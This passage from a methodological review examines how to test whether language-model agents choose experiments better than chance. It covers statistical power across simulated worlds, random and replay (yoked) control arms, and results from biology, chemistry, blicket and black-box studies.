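The two agents spent 93% and 95% of the money, and about half of their experiments tested a true driver of the disease. But they found about the same share of the drivers as they had without experiments. None of the nine models tested the pairs of proteins whose difference appears mainly over five years, although a knockdown could have separated them. The agents seem to have used the extra money to confirm drivers they could already find. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues' agent had a budget 125 times larger, it mostly ran more of the same poor experiments.

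The study could still have missed a modest benefit. Its comparison of the two leading agents averaged three runs per agent in each world, and the 95% confidence interval for that comparison was almost 10 points wide. The budget comparison had only one run at each budget. Some weaker models scored higher with $2 million, but one of them received only one experiment in total and another only four, so experimental evidence can't explain those two models' gains.

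### How many worlds

Even when both arms use the same worlds, two sources of uncertainty remain. The true gain varies from world to world, with a standard deviation of τ. An agent's score also varies when it repeats the same world, with a standard deviation of σ. With W worlds and r runs per arm in each, the standard error of the average gain is

√[(τ² + 2σ²/r) / W]

More runs reduce only the second term, while more worlds reduce both. Fifty runs per arm in each of four worlds still give only four independent measurements of how the gain varies between worlds. Margolis and colleagues therefore average each model's three runs in a world before comparing models, giving 20 data points per model instead of 60.

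For an 80% chance of detecting a gain at the usual 5% level, the gain has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Suppose the true gain averages 10 points, with τ = 15 and σ = 20. The number of worlds needed is then 7.85 × (15² + 2 × 20²/r)/10²:

| Runs per arm in each world | Worlds needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 162 |
| 4 | 34 | 272 |
| Unlimited | 18 | – |

If new worlds are easy to create, one run per arm in each of 81 worlds is the best use of computing time. Repeated runs help when worlds are scarce, but at least 18 worlds are still necessary, however many runs each one gets.

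Comparing two agents' gains takes more worlds than comparing their scores, because a difference in gains combines four noisy numbers per world instead of two. With the same spreads, detecting a 10-point difference in scores again takes 81 worlds. If the two agents' gains vary independently across worlds, the variance doubles, and detecting a 10-point difference in gains takes 161. The difference is also likely to be smaller than the gains. If one agent gains 10 points and the other 5, detecting the 5-point difference takes 644 worlds. A paper can therefore find a significant gain for one agent and no significant gain for another without having shown that the first chooses better.

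The test should use the difference between arms within each world. A paired t-test does this for numerical scores. So does the sign-flip test that Deb and colleagues use, which randomly reverses the signs of the differences to see how often chance alone produces an average difference as large as the observed one. For pass-or-fail results, only worlds where the agent passes in one arm and fails in the other carry information about the difference. If the agent passes only with its own data in 10 worlds and only with random data in 2, an exact sign test gives p = 0.039, regardless of how many worlds it passes in both arms or fails in both.

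Different statistical tests can give different results on the same data. Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol in 16 of the 20 worlds in DrugTargetWorld, by an average of 4.6 points. The sign test, which counts only wins, gave p = 0.012, while the t-test, which also uses the size of the score differences, gave p = 0.062. Evaluators should name their main test before they see the results.

Researchers should also run a pilot to choose the budgets. At 40 calls, the council in LLM-IDEA did better in five pairs of runs and tied in three (one-sided p = 0.031). But Shetty and Braga-Neto had planned to correct for testing three caps (15, 40 and 130 calls). After the complete tie at 15, the result at 40 could no longer reach significance, regardless of the result at 130.

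### A checklist for reading a comparison

- In what unit does the paper measure the budget, and how much did each arm actually spend?
- Did every arm have the same starting data, prompt, sample sizes and menu of experiments?
- How many turns and tokens did the agent have for interpreting its data in each arm, and could it still see all of the results?
- What ended each run, and how did the evaluator decide how much data its passive partner would get?
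- At this budget, how do a good design and a random one score with the same strong inference method?
- Does the paper report scores at several budgets?
- How many independent worlds are there, as opposed to runs?
- Does the statistical test compare the arms within each world?
- If the paper says that one agent chooses better than another, does it test the difference between their gains?

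## Whether language-model agents choose better than chance

Two studies from late 2026 compared a language model's choice of experiments with random choice, and the model did better in both. Igoe and colleagues had models choose among published biological results. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues had an agent choose which chemical reactions to measure. In two other systems, an algorithm makes the final choice. *LLM-AutoSciLab* combines its algorithm with a language model, while ATLAS, which Éltető and colleagues tested on simulated learners, uses no language model.

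| Study | What picks the experiments | What "random" means | Same inference in both arms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igoe and colleagues | A prompted model, or a program that calculates expected information | Any remaining result, with equal probability | Yes |
| Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | A random order, calculated but never run | No random arm |
| *LLM-AutoSciLab* | A formula, within regions that a language model proposes | Random interventions on a gene network | No |
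| Éltető and colleagues | A formula applied to a set of neural networks | Coin-flip rewards, or rewards that drift at random | Yes |

### Choosing from a list of sixteen results

Each episode in the biology test starts with a hypothesis, for example that a certain drug makes a certain gene more active in one line of cancer cells. The chooser sees descriptions of 16 experiments and reveals their results one at a time. Igoe and colleagues used 512 episodes from each of three areas: how drugs affect genes, which genes cancer cells need to grow, and how genetic variants relate to human traits.

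The same model read the results for every chooser, so inference was fixed. This reader was Ibis0, an open model that the team had trained to state accurate probabilities. An experiment's score was its information gain, meaning how far its result reduced Ibis0's uncertainty about the hypothesis. A hypothesis with even odds carries one bit of uncertainty, so one bit is the most that any result could remove. The first experiment removed far less on average:

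| Chooser | Information from the first experiment (bits) |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.023 |
| Best prompted language model | 0.062 |
| Program using real results from the training data | 0.131 |
| Program using simulated results | 0.155 |

The best prompted model gained 2.7 times as much information as random choice. Some of that advantage takes little skill, because roughly 40% of each list is deliberately unrelated controls. If the controls carry no information, a chooser that avoided them and otherwise picked at random would gain 0.023/0.6, or about 0.038 bits, which is 40% of the way from random choice to the best prompted model.

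Prior knowledge could explain much of the rest. The genes, drugs and cell lines keep their real names, so a model can use what it has read about them to guess which results will matter. A human biologist would do the same, but the finding may not hold in settings where the names give no information.

When the team reused its probability prompt to ask models to choose experiments, some models answered with a probability, and the software silently picked an experiment at random for them. Those models would have seemed to choose no better than chance, so the team wrote a separate prompt for choosing. The same fault could easily go unnoticed in other studies.

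The first choice is also an unreliable guide to the whole sequence. In the threshold world, the best first cut yields 1 bit and a random one averages 0.76 bits, but after four cuts the scores are 100% and 29%. In the biology test, the early lead shrinks. The best program got almost seven times as much information as random choice from its first experiment, but it needed only 30% to 40% fewer experiments to reach a given level of belief in the truth. By that measure, it was only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5. All the choosers draw on the same 16 results, so their evidence becomes more alike as the list runs out.

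Results vary widely in other environments. Agents barely beat random selection in Gogleva and colleagues' simulated organisms, but the best agent scored far higher than random selection in one set of ACED-Bench tasks.

### When an algorithm makes the choice

The two programs in the biology test pick the experiment with the highest expected information gain (EIG), which is the average reduction in uncertainty that an experiment promises before anyone sees its result. For each candidate, the program imagines a result that supports the claim the experiment tests and one that does not. It then asks Ibis0 how uncertain it would be about the main hypothesis after each:

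EIG = H(now) − [p × H(after a supporting result) + (1 − p) × H(after a non-supporting result)]

Here H is the uncertainty in bits, and p is the probability of a supporting result.

Ibis0 supplies all the beliefs in this calculation. But when Igoe and colleagues asked Ibis0 directly to name the best experiment, it did no better than the other prompted models. Accurate beliefs were therefore not enough to produce good choices, and most of the gain over random choice came from combining them with an explicit calculation.

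The scoring may also favor the programs, because they look for results that will reduce Ibis0's uncertainty, which is what the score measures. Opus 5 was instead asked which result would most change its own belief, and its choices might have been more useful to a reader other than Ibis0. Even with this possible scoring advantage, the programs were statistically tied with the leading prompted models in the drug episodes. The programs' lead came mainly from the other two areas.

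LLM-AutoSciLab also uses a formula to make the final choice. A small language model first suggests several possible laws. A larger one, GPT-4o-mini in the main tests, then proposes regions where experiments might tell them apart. Within those regions, the formula favors points where the laws' predictions differ most, measured by the standard deviation of their logarithms. For example, the laws y = x and y = x² both predict 1 at x = 1, so an experiment there cannot separate them. At x = 100 they predict 100 and 10,000, whose base-10 logarithms are 2 and 4, giving a standard deviation of 1.

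*LLM-AutoSciLab* removed this hypothesis-guided selection in one ablation (a test that removes a single part of a system), and performance dropped substantially on all three benchmarks. The paper does not make clear how experiments were chosen instead, so the drop does not show that hypothesis-guided selection is better than random choice.

The paper includes a random arm on 45 simulated gene networks, where each system has 20 experiments to work out which genes activate or repress which others. The edge score (F1) combines the share of true connections a system finds with the share of its proposed connections that are real.

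| System | Edge score | Whole networks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random interventions | 36% | 2% |
| Interventions where uncertainty is highest | 50% | 4% |
| Language model alone | 50% | 0% |
| Language model that can run code | 55% | 0% |
| GIES, a causal-discovery algorithm, on a fixed dataset | 56% | 7% |
| LLM-AutoSciLab | 72% | 31% |

The language model alone beat random interventions by 15 points on the edge score. The standard deviations across three seeds were below 5 points, so the gap is unlikely to be luck. But these systems also differ in how they interpret their data. GIES scored 21 points more than the random arm without choosing any experiments, so the 15-point gap could come entirely from better inference. To find out, an evaluator would have to give the language model data from random interventions and ask it to infer the network.

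The full system's lead is hard to attribute for the same reason, since it adds a fitting procedure and a memory as well as the formula. The memory can also include how far the current equation is from the true law, a check that a scientist in a real laboratory would not have. If an equation from the middle of a run did clearly better on such a check, the system keeps it as its final answer.

ATLAS is cleaner evidence for the value of an algorithm. It trains a set of small neural networks, each a different theory of how a simulated learner responds to rewards, and looks for a sequence of rewards that would make them behave differently. The score for a sequence is

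1/[K(K − 1)] × Σ (ℓᵢᵢ − ℓᵢⱼ), summed over all pairs of different networks i and j

where K is the number of networks and ℓᵢⱼ is the average log-probability that network j assigns to behavior simulated by network i. The score is high when each network finds its own behavior much more likely than the others do. ATLAS starts from 128 random sequences, flips one reward at a time, keeps each flip that raises the score, and runs the best sequence it finds.

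The networks train from scratch on the experimental data, so they could not have learned the answer from texts on learning theory. Éltető and colleagues also used the same inference in every arm, so the gain over random experiments comes from the selection method. The evidence covers only two simulated learners. With eight ATLAS runs and ten random ones, ATLAS predicted the first learner's behavior significantly better after 20 experiments and the second learner's after 100.

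ATLAS also shows that the measured benefit of choosing experiments depends on the random comparator. For the second learner, 1,000 experiments with coin-flip rewards were enough to recover the correct structure, which the expert design's drifting rewards never did reliably. Comparing ATLAS only with the drifting rewards would have overstated how much it gains by choosing.

### Finding the best option or learning the rule

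Unlike in the other three studies, the agent in the chemistry study had to find the reaction that produced the largest amount of an organic dye, on a plate of 28 wells. Six oxidants at four doses each filled 24 wells, and the other four were controls. Measuring a well takes one injection into an instrument that separates and identifies the well's chemicals.

In the physical experiment, the operator asked for every well to be measured, so that run could not test the agent's choices. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues then replayed the stored measurements in 23 simulated campaigns with different limits on injections. The agent, running on Claude Opus 5, could see a well's data only after selecting it. The last column of the table is calculated from the plate layout, and the other figures follow from the study.

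| Injections allowed | Campaigns that found the best well | Chance that random wells include the best one | Chance that random wells include every oxidant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 3 | 4% | 0% |
| 2 | 0 of 3 | 7% | 0% |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 14% | 0% |
| 8 | 3 of 3 | 29% | 11% |
| 12 | 3 of 3 | 43% | 53% |
| 16 | 3 of 3 | 57% | 86% |
| 20 | 1 of 1 | 71% | 98% |
| 24 | 3 of 3 | 86% | Over 99% |
| 28 | 1 of 1 | 100% | 100% |

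The agent typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection, while a random order would reach it at injection 14.5 on average. Random picks would have included the best well in all 14 campaigns with eight or more injections only about once in 6,500 tries, so luck is a poor explanation. This calculation slightly favors random choice because it assumes that whoever reads the data always recognizes the best well.

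However, a random order may be easy to beat on this plate. The best well contained the highest dose of potassium permanganate. A fixed schedule that measured the highest dose of each oxidant first would have reached it by the sixth injection at the latest, without any adaptive choice. Choosing that schedule benefits from hindsight, since a large dose can also use up the starting material without making much dye. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues do not claim that the agent would beat a fixed schedule or a standard optimization algorithm, and they leave those comparisons to future work.

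The agent could also see the oxidants' names, and the model's training data presumably included a lot about permanganate. Replaying the plate with coded names, or using plates on which a less obvious oxidant works best, would show how much of the advantage depends on knowing chemistry.

In the single campaign that allowed all 28 injections, the agent worked through the plate in order and reached the best well at injection 21, later than a random order would on average. Because it could measure every well, it had no need to be selective. This is only one run, but it suggests that an agent's choices when it has plenty of injections may not show how well it can choose when injections are limited.

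The last two columns of the table show why random data serve the two aims differently. Finding the best reaction requires measuring one particular well, while comparing the oxidants requires measuring at least one of the several wells that contain each oxidant. After 16 random injections, there is a 57% chance of having measured the best well and an 86% chance of having tried every oxidant. Trying each oxidant once may not be enough to rank them correctly, but random selection still covers the plate quickly.

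The agent recovered the full ranking in every campaign with at least 12 injections. The order of the three middle oxidants is less meaningful, because their yields differ by no more than the measurement error. The simulator always returns the same file for a well, so the agent can reproduce an order that might change if someone repeated the reactions.

Data that are ideal for finding the best option can be worse than random data for learning a rule. Suppose an output rises in a straight line as a dose goes from 0 to 1, with equal noise everywhere. Someone looking for the highest output will soon measure only near 1, and those measurements give a poor estimate of the slope. Random doses across the whole range give a much better one. The best design for estimating the slope puts half the measurements at each end, and random doses need three times as many measurements to match its precision.

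Some of the baselines in *LLM-AutoSciLab* fit this pattern. These all used PySR, a program that searches for equations, but chose their data differently. The table gives the share of laws whose form each recovered, with 20 experiments per physics task and 60 per enzyme task.

| Choice of experiments | Altered laws of physics | Enzyme reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Non-adaptive | 24.1% | 7.9% |
| Bayesian optimization | 24.5% | 5.3% |
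| Bayesian design with a fixed list of mechanisms | 11.1% | 31.6% |

Bayesian optimization is normally a way to find the highest output in few trials, and here it gave essentially no advantage in learning laws. The third method chose experiments that would separate the mechanisms on a list written in advance. It did well on enzymes, where many of the true laws come from textbooks, and worse than non-adaptive data on physics, where the laws had been altered and were probably not on the list. (This method also reads its data partly through the list, so its inference differs from that of the other two.)

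When GPT-4o-mini chose its own experiments and wrote the laws without PySR, it recovered 6.5% of the physics laws and none of the enzyme laws. An equation-finding program did better with data not adapted to the problem. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so newer models may well do better, but the result shows that choosing experiments can help very little when a model is bad at inferring laws from the data.

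### Where the random arm is missing

A benchmark can have a random baseline without testing whether agents choose experiments better than chance. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 256 episodes. Each episode presents cases described by eight measurements, such as those of a patient or a factory, and a hidden rule determines which of four actions is best for each case. Before acting on a batch of cases, the agent may test invented cases to see how well each action would work. The rule changes partway through without warning.

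The main score is 0% for an agent that picks its actions at random and 100% for one that always picks the best action. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67%, and GPT-6 Sol scored 62%. However, the random baseline randomizes the agent's answers but not its probes.

In one variant of the benchmark, Wang and colleagues left each batch of cases visible after the agent acted on it, instead of hiding it as usual. The benchmark draws these cases largely at random, so this variant comes close to supplying random data. Scores rose by 9.4 points on average, and four models gained more than 15. But the agents had these cases in addition to their own probes, so they had more data in total. The extra cases also resembled the test cases, and some came from after the rule change. Any of these advantages could explain the improvement, so it does not show that the agents' own probes were worse than random data.

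Forcing agents to probe more raised the average number of different probes from 34 to 54, but scores fell by 2 points. Wang and colleagues suspect that the agents choose uninformative probes, but acknowledge that they did not measure this directly. The natural way to check would be to replace an agent's probes with an equal number of random ones, but none of the four main settings does this.

The blicket test raises the same problem in a much smaller setting. Psychologists designed it to study how children work out causes. A machine lights up in response to certain objects, called "blickets". Any one blicket is enough under an OR rule, while an AND rule requires all the blickets to be on the machine together. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), GX-Chen and colleagues (2025) found that language-model agents reliably work out OR rules but fail on AND rules, a bias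 that human adults share.

Poor choice of tests could produce this bias. Suppose a learner knows that two of four objects are blickets, but not which two or which rule applies. If it tests each object alone under an OR rule, the machine lights up for only two of them, so the learner identifies both the blickets and the rule. Under an AND rule, the machine never lights up. The learner can then tell that the rule is AND, but it has only a 17% chance of guessing the right pair out of six.

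Random tests have no such bias if each object has a 50% chance of being included. Putting some of the objects on an AND machine always gives the opposite result from putting the remaining objects on an OR machine, so a learner that interprets random tests perfectly does equally well under both rules. A learner that tests objects one at a time would do better than random choice under the OR rule and worse under the AND rule, and averaging over the two could hide both results.

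*Failing to Falsify* (2026), another blicket study, reports that models with less confirmation bias (the tendency to run tests that fit what one already believes) did better on the task overall. This is a correlation, and a model that reasons well might both choose better tests and interpret the results better. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), also a blicket study, gave six models the same freedom to explore as human adults, with 48 trials per model. Because the people and models all chose their own tests, comparing them can show which did best, but not whether any of them beat random choice.

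The failure on AND rules could equally come from inference, if a model assumes an OR rule and interprets every result accordingly. Giving the model random tests would help separate the two explanations. If it then did as well on AND rules as on OR rules, its own choice of tests probably caused the failure. If it still failed on AND rules alone, better tests would probably not be enough to fix the problem.

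## Replaying one learner's experiments to another

Selection gain combines the quality of an agent's data with any advantage the agent has in interpreting data it chose. The replay arm separates the two by giving the replay learner the same data as the chooser, so any difference in their scores must come from one of them having chosen the data. Psychologists call this a yoked control because it ties one learner's data to another's choices.

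### Splitting the selection gain

To run a replay arm with a language model, the evaluator saves every experiment and result from a self-chosen session. A fresh session of the same model then gets the same task description and the same results, in the same order and at the same pace, but chooses nothing. With a random arm as well, the selection gain splits into two parts:

- Benefit of having chosen = S(self, agent) − S(replay, agent)
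- Data-quality gain = S(replay, agent) − S(random, agent)

The table applies this to three agents that always halve the range in the threshold world.

| Agent | Self-chosen | Replay | Random | Benefit of having chosen (points) | Data-quality gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every record correctly | 100% | 100% | 29% | 0 | 71 |
| Misreads half of all records | 53% | 53% | 18% | 0 | 36 |
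| Misreads half of the records it did not choose | 100% | 53% | 18% | 47 | 36 |

The last agent appeared earlier, with a selection gain of 82 points (the two parts add up to 83 here because of rounding). Better reading of its own data accounted for 11 points in that calculation and accounts for 47 here. Both figures are correct, since the benefit of accurate reading depends on the data used to measure it. Accurate reading adds only 11 points when the data are random, because even a perfect reader can't get much from them, but it adds 47 when the data contain the answer.

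A perfect reader learns the same amount from a set of experiments whether it or its partner chose them, provided the partner knew nothing the reader doesn't. The partner's choices then depended only on the task description and earlier results, which are both in the replayed record, so the choices add no information. But if the partner is an expert who goes straight to the hot position among 16, the choice itself hints at where that position is.

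Replay also avoids the bias that appeared in the hot-position world when passive learners received as many random tests as an agent that stopped early. A replay learner sees the same tests that ended the agent's run, including the hits, so it also scores 56%.

### From electric shocks to television antennas

The design comes from research on animals. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) describes the classic version, in which one dog of each pair could end each electric shock by pressing a panel with its head. Its yoked partner received the same shocks but could not end them, and was later worse at escaping. Psychologists at first concluded that the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. On a revised account, the difference comes from what the dogs with control learned. One reason to run a third arm is that a gap between partners doesn't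 show which of the two changed.

The 2026 paper applies the design to two copies of one language model, but one copy controls its training rewards rather than its experiments. This control gave it an advantage in later training. But replaying the answers in a copy that received no rewards reproduced much of the benefit, so a large part of it seems to have come from the answers themselves.

Psychologists have also used yoking to study how people learn causes. In an experiment published in 2006, 17 students pressed buttons to work out which of four colored lights switched on which others, and 17 more watched an animation of the same presses. The choosers worked out the complete wiring 54% of the time and the watchers 29%. In a second experiment, the yoked learners pressed the buttons themselves but followed instructions about which to press. The choosers still did better, at 49% against 20%,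 so physical activity didn't explain the gap. In a third, everyone watched the same 40 presses. They got 85% of the wirings right when the presses came in a systematic order and 60% when the order was scrambled, which is a good reason for a replay arm to preserve the order.

Markant and Gureckis (2010), in *Category Learning Through Active Sampling*, tested 180 students on drawings of television antennas. The antennas varied in size and angle, and each received one of two channels. Some students designed antennas and learned which channel each received. Others saw antennas chosen at random, and a yoked group saw the antennas the first group had designed. The students who designed antennas were more accurate than both passive groups, which did about equally well.

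Students who designed their own antennas scored higher when their designs were closer to the boundary between the channels. The correlation between distance from the boundary and accuracy was −0.42 when the boundary depended on one feature and −0.80 when it depended on both. The yoked students saw the same antennas but did not detectably benefit from designs closer to the boundary. Their correlations were 0.36 and −0.05, and neither was statistically significant.

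In *Is it better to select or to receive?*, Markant and Gureckis (2014) weigh two explanations for such results. Choosing data might make people more attentive and motivated. Or people may collect data to test their own hypothesis, which makes the data more useful to them than to someone considering a different one.

A small example shows how the second explanation works. Suppose a machine follows rule W, and learners can run either a test that separates W from rule X or one that separates W from rule Y. Half of all learners are deciding between W and X, and the other half between W and Y. Each chooser runs the test that separates its two rules, so it always identifies W. A replay learner gets the result of whichever test its partner picked. Half the time the partner was deciding between the same two rules, so the result identifies W. Otherwise the result doesn't help, and the learner guesses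 between its two rules. Replay learners are therefore right 75% of the time, and the 25-point gap arises entirely because some of them get results from a test chosen to separate a different pair of rules.

The antenna data contain some direct evidence for this explanation. Markant and Gureckis used each student's answers to estimate where that student believed the boundary lay. The antennas were closer to the chooser's believed boundary than to the partner's.

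If choosing helped only by improving attention, it should help with every kind of rule. *The impact of biased hypothesis generation on self-directed learning* (Markant, 2016) reports that in the 2014 experiment, choosing helped people learn one-feature rules but not two-feature rules. Markant suspected that the drawings encouraged people to think about one feature at a time. With these drawings, average scores were 94% on one-feature rules and 71% on two-feature rules. With rectangles, whose height and width are easy to compare, the scores were 81% and 88%. Everyone in this comparison chose their own examples, so the results show that the wrong kind of hypothesis limits choosers, but not that a mismatch is what holds back yoked learners.

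*When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?* (MacDonald and Frank, 2016) repeated the antenna task online and again found that yoked learners did worse than choosers with the same data. But choosing also helped with two-feature rules, as it had in 2010. The finding that yoked learners do worse has therefore held up better than the claim that choosing helps only with some kinds of rules.

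### Church's objection

In 1964, the psychologist R. M. Church argued that chance differences between partners can produce a gap between the groups even when control has no effect. Job (1987) explains the argument in *Learned helplessness in chickens*. Suppose half of all animals are sensitive to shock. Sensitive animals with control escape quickly, so they and their partners receive short shocks. Insensitive animals with control escape slowly, so they and their partners receive long shocks. If long shocks harm only sensitive animals, no animal with control is harmed, but a quarter of the yoked animals are, namely the sensitive ones with insensitive partners. Assigning animals to the groups at random doesn't prevent this, because the harm comes from the pairing.

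Church also described a version in which each animal's sensitivity changes from moment to moment. An animal with control can end a shock sooner when it is more sensitive, but its partner cannot.

Job tested the first version by yoking two chickens to each chicken that had control. If the pattern of shocks caused the effect, the two yoked chickens should have performed similarly in later tests, since they had received identical shocks. The correlation between them was 0.02, but with only nine pairs, the true correlation could plausibly have been anywhere from about −0.65 to 0.68. Job's stronger evidence is that 16 of the 18 yoked chickens showed the effect, when even a generous form of Church's argument predicts half. Job notes that the moment-to-moment version remained untested.

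Cormier (1974), in *Bias in Avoidance-Yoked Eyelid Conditioning Comparisons*, reached the opposite conclusion from experiments with 228 rabbits. The experiments used several safeguards, including matching the animals before pairing them and yoking animals to themselves. Cormier attributed the differences between choosers and yoked partners in this task to the bias Church had described. The objection therefore seems to matter only in some tasks.

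Using language models avoids part of the problem, because an evaluator can pair two copies with identical weights. But two sessions of the same model can still pursue different hypotheses, and the example with rules W, X and Y shows that this alone can lower replay learners' scores by 25 points. Church would count that difference as bias, while on Markant and Gureckis's account it reflects the main reason that choosing helps. The difference is what an evaluator should measure to find out whether data are more useful to the session that chose them, but it is a confound if the question is whether the act of choosing makes an agent reason better.

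An evaluator can remove the confound by copying a session just before it picks an experiment, so that the original and the copy have the same notes and hypotheses. The original then picks an experiment, and the copy receives it as an instruction, much like the students who pressed buttons on request. The evaluator would need to make a new copy before each experiment, since the two sessions' notes and hypotheses would soon differ.

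### Twins in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, saw a similar failure in machines before anyone ran a replay arm with language models. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this failure the tandem effect. An active program plays a video game and learns from its own play. A passive program with the same architecture trains on the same stream of data but generally fails to learn the game well. After long training on 57 Atari games, the two programs preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations on average.

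The programs gave similar values to the actions that the active one preferred, but agreed less on the values of other actions. This is probably because the active program tries any action it overrates, and the result corrects its estimate. The passive program may overrate a different action that the active one never tries, so the data can't correct the error. This resembles the mismatch of hypotheses in people.

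The comparison with language-model agents is loose, because these programs change their weights as they learn, while an agent in a replay arm usually only reads a record. Studies also differ in when the passive learner receives its data. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025), the passive agent had its partner's complete final record from the first training step, whereas the passive program in the Atari tests learned alongside its partner.

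### Three kinds of black box

Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, brought the yoked design to experimenting language models. They built three kinds of black box, each with a hidden rule that the model had to describe:

- **Programs.** Each of 100 programs turns one list of numbers into another, for example by returning only the third number.
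- **Formal languages.** Each of 46 rules generates strings of letters, such as some number of As followed by the same number of Bs.
- **Equations.** A formula from economics assigns a value to a basket of goods. The model sees two baskets and learns which is worth more, and has to work out the formula's parameters.

In the random arm, GPT-4o received between 2 and 100 random observations. It started the self-chosen arm with 10 random observations and then made 5 to 50 queries. At each turn it could ask for the output of an input it chose, propose an output and learn whether it was right, or stop. A second GPT-4o model graded the descriptions of programs and languages out of 10. The score for equations depended on how close the parameters were to the true ones.

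With random data, GPT-4o stopped improving after about 10 observations. Geng and colleagues compared it with Bayesian reference algorithms, which weigh a large set of possible rules against all the data. GPT-4o started ahead of the reference algorithms on programs and languages, probably because of its prior knowledge, but they kept improving with more observations. The reference algorithms had an easier problem because their set of possible rules was designed to include the true one.

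When GPT-4o chose its own data, its scores rose steadily with the number of queries on all three kinds of box and were clearly higher than with random data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1 also improved in nearly every case when they could make their own queries.

Geng and colleagues gave GPT-4o's data to the Bayesian reference and found that these data were not generally more informative than random data. They then ran a replay arm, in which GPT-4o passively received the queries and answers from its own earlier sessions. It scored lower than it had in those sessions on all three kinds of box.

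In a transfer test, Llama 3.3 received GPT-4o's queries and answers. It did about as well as with random observations, or slightly better, but consistently worse than when it made its own queries. Geng and colleagues conclude that the data mainly help the model that collected them, and that part of the benefit comes from testing and revising its own beliefs.

Their analysis of errors suggests how this might work. They examined 20 failures with random data for each kind of box. On programs, 17 of the 20 descriptions were too complicated. On equations, 16 of the 20 failed to use the available data. In one case, the true program returned the third number in a list, but GPT-4o described it as sorting the list first and returning the third smallest number. The first observation ruled this out, because the output was 5 and the third smallest number was 51. A model that has to predict an output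 and then sees "incorrect" is less likely to miss such a mistake.

Choosing its own queries didn't help GPT-4o on a fourth kind of box, a board game with unknown winning conditions. Geng and colleagues suspect that the queries were too demanding, because the model had to set up a board, propose a move and predict the result. On programs, the benefit of choosing shrank as the hidden rule became more complex, but on equations it was larger for the harder cases.

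### What the replay arm left out

The replay arm removed GPT-4o's written analyses as well as its opportunity to choose. In the self-chosen arm, the model could write an analysis of the data once every five queries, which gave it up to ten chances to revise its view in a 50-query session. The gap between the arms could therefore come entirely from the notes and the extra reasoning.

Geng and colleagues compared ways to prepare a query, and their scores give some idea of how much the writing matters. All of these scores come from sessions in which GPT-4o chose its own queries.

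| What GPT-4o wrote before querying | Programs | Formal languages | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.4 | 24.1 | 34.8 |
| A description of its hypothesis | 47.6 | 28.6 | 38.8 |
| Its hypothesis as a Python program | 19.2 | 22.8 | 39.9 |
| A free analysis of the data | 50.8 | 34.7 | 38.0 |

Free analysis added 7.4 points on programs, 10.6 on languages and 3.2 on equations. Some of this gain may have come from better queries, so the table doesn't show how much the notes would help a replay learner. Still, the writing affects scores too much to leave it out of one arm. Notes can also lower scores, as when having to write Python cut the score on programs by more than half.

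Human watchers didn't have this disadvantage. In the experiment with colored lights, both groups could take notes and saw events unfold one at a time. The human studies are therefore better evidence than the GPT-4o replay arm that choosing itself matters.

The formal languages have a different problem in the comparison with random data. In the random arm, GPT-4o saw only valid strings. When it made its own queries, the box could also reject a string. Rejections are very useful because valid strings never directly contradict a rule that is too broad. In one session, the true rule required equal numbers of As and Bs, followed by twice as many Cs. GPT-4o's first rule allowed the numbers of As and Bs to differ. GPT-4o then tested strings with unequal numbers and corrected the rule after the box rejected them.

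The self-chosen arm could therefore learn from rejected strings, which the random arm never saw, so some of the gain on languages may not come from skill in choosing. An evaluator could fix this by giving the random arm labeled valid and invalid strings. The invalid ones would need to be near misses, because random letters would usually break several rules at once. The replay comparison doesn't have this problem, since the replayed record includes the rejections.

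The transfer result is also ambiguous. Llama did worse with GPT-4o's data than when it chose its own experiments, but this could be because the data came from another model or because Llama had become passive. The comparison lacks a condition in which Llama passively reads data from its own earlier sessions. If Llama scored no better with those data than with GPT-4o's, the loss would have come from being passive, and there would be no reason to think that the data suited only the model that collected them.

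The significance tests also treat three random seeds as if they were three subjects, so they can show that a result repeats on these boxes but not that it would hold on others. The grader based half of each program's score on simplicity, so some of the improvement may have come from the model expressing a rule it had already found more simply.

All of these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models are far better at reasoning from data, so the 2025 figures aren't reliable estimates for a current agent. DeepSeek-R1, the only model in the study that reasoned at length before answering, showed signs of continuing to learn from larger sets of random observations, although it didn't clearly outperform the others overall. Later models may not level off after 10 observations, and the gap between choosing and replay may be smaller for them.

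### Choosing, watching and proposing

*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* has the fullest yoked comparison on a blicket task, but only for people. The 306 adults had to find the blickets among four objects and say whether the machine followed an OR rule or an AND rule. One group of 102 chose their own tests. Another 102 each watched the tests and results of one chooser. The last 102 proposed tests of their own, but the outcomes they received came from a chooser's tests. Half of each group faced an AND rule, with these results:

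| Group | Found exactly the right objects | Identified the AND rule |
|---|---|---|
| Choosers | 69% | 82% |
| Watchers | 45% | 69% |
| Proposers | 12% | 57% |

The 24-point gap between choosers and watchers is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Since each watcher saw the same evidence as a chooser, the gap can't come from better data. It could still come from mismatched hypotheses or from watchers paying less attention.

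The researchers included the proposers to find out whether planning tests is enough to produce the benefit. They conclude that it isn't, and that people need to see the outcomes of the tests they choose. But the proposers did much worse than the watchers, which is odd if planning merely failed to help. The proposers' scores were close to chance. With four objects there are 16 possible sets, so a random guess finds the right set 6% of the time, and a random guess at the rule is right half the time.

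The 12% may reflect misleading data more than the loss of control, because the outcomes people saw came from tests other than the ones they proposed. Suppose someone proposes testing objects 1 and 2 but sees the outcome of a test of objects 3 and 4. If they connect that outcome with their own test, they are reasoning from false evidence. A fairer version would let people propose a test, then clearly show them a different test with its own result.

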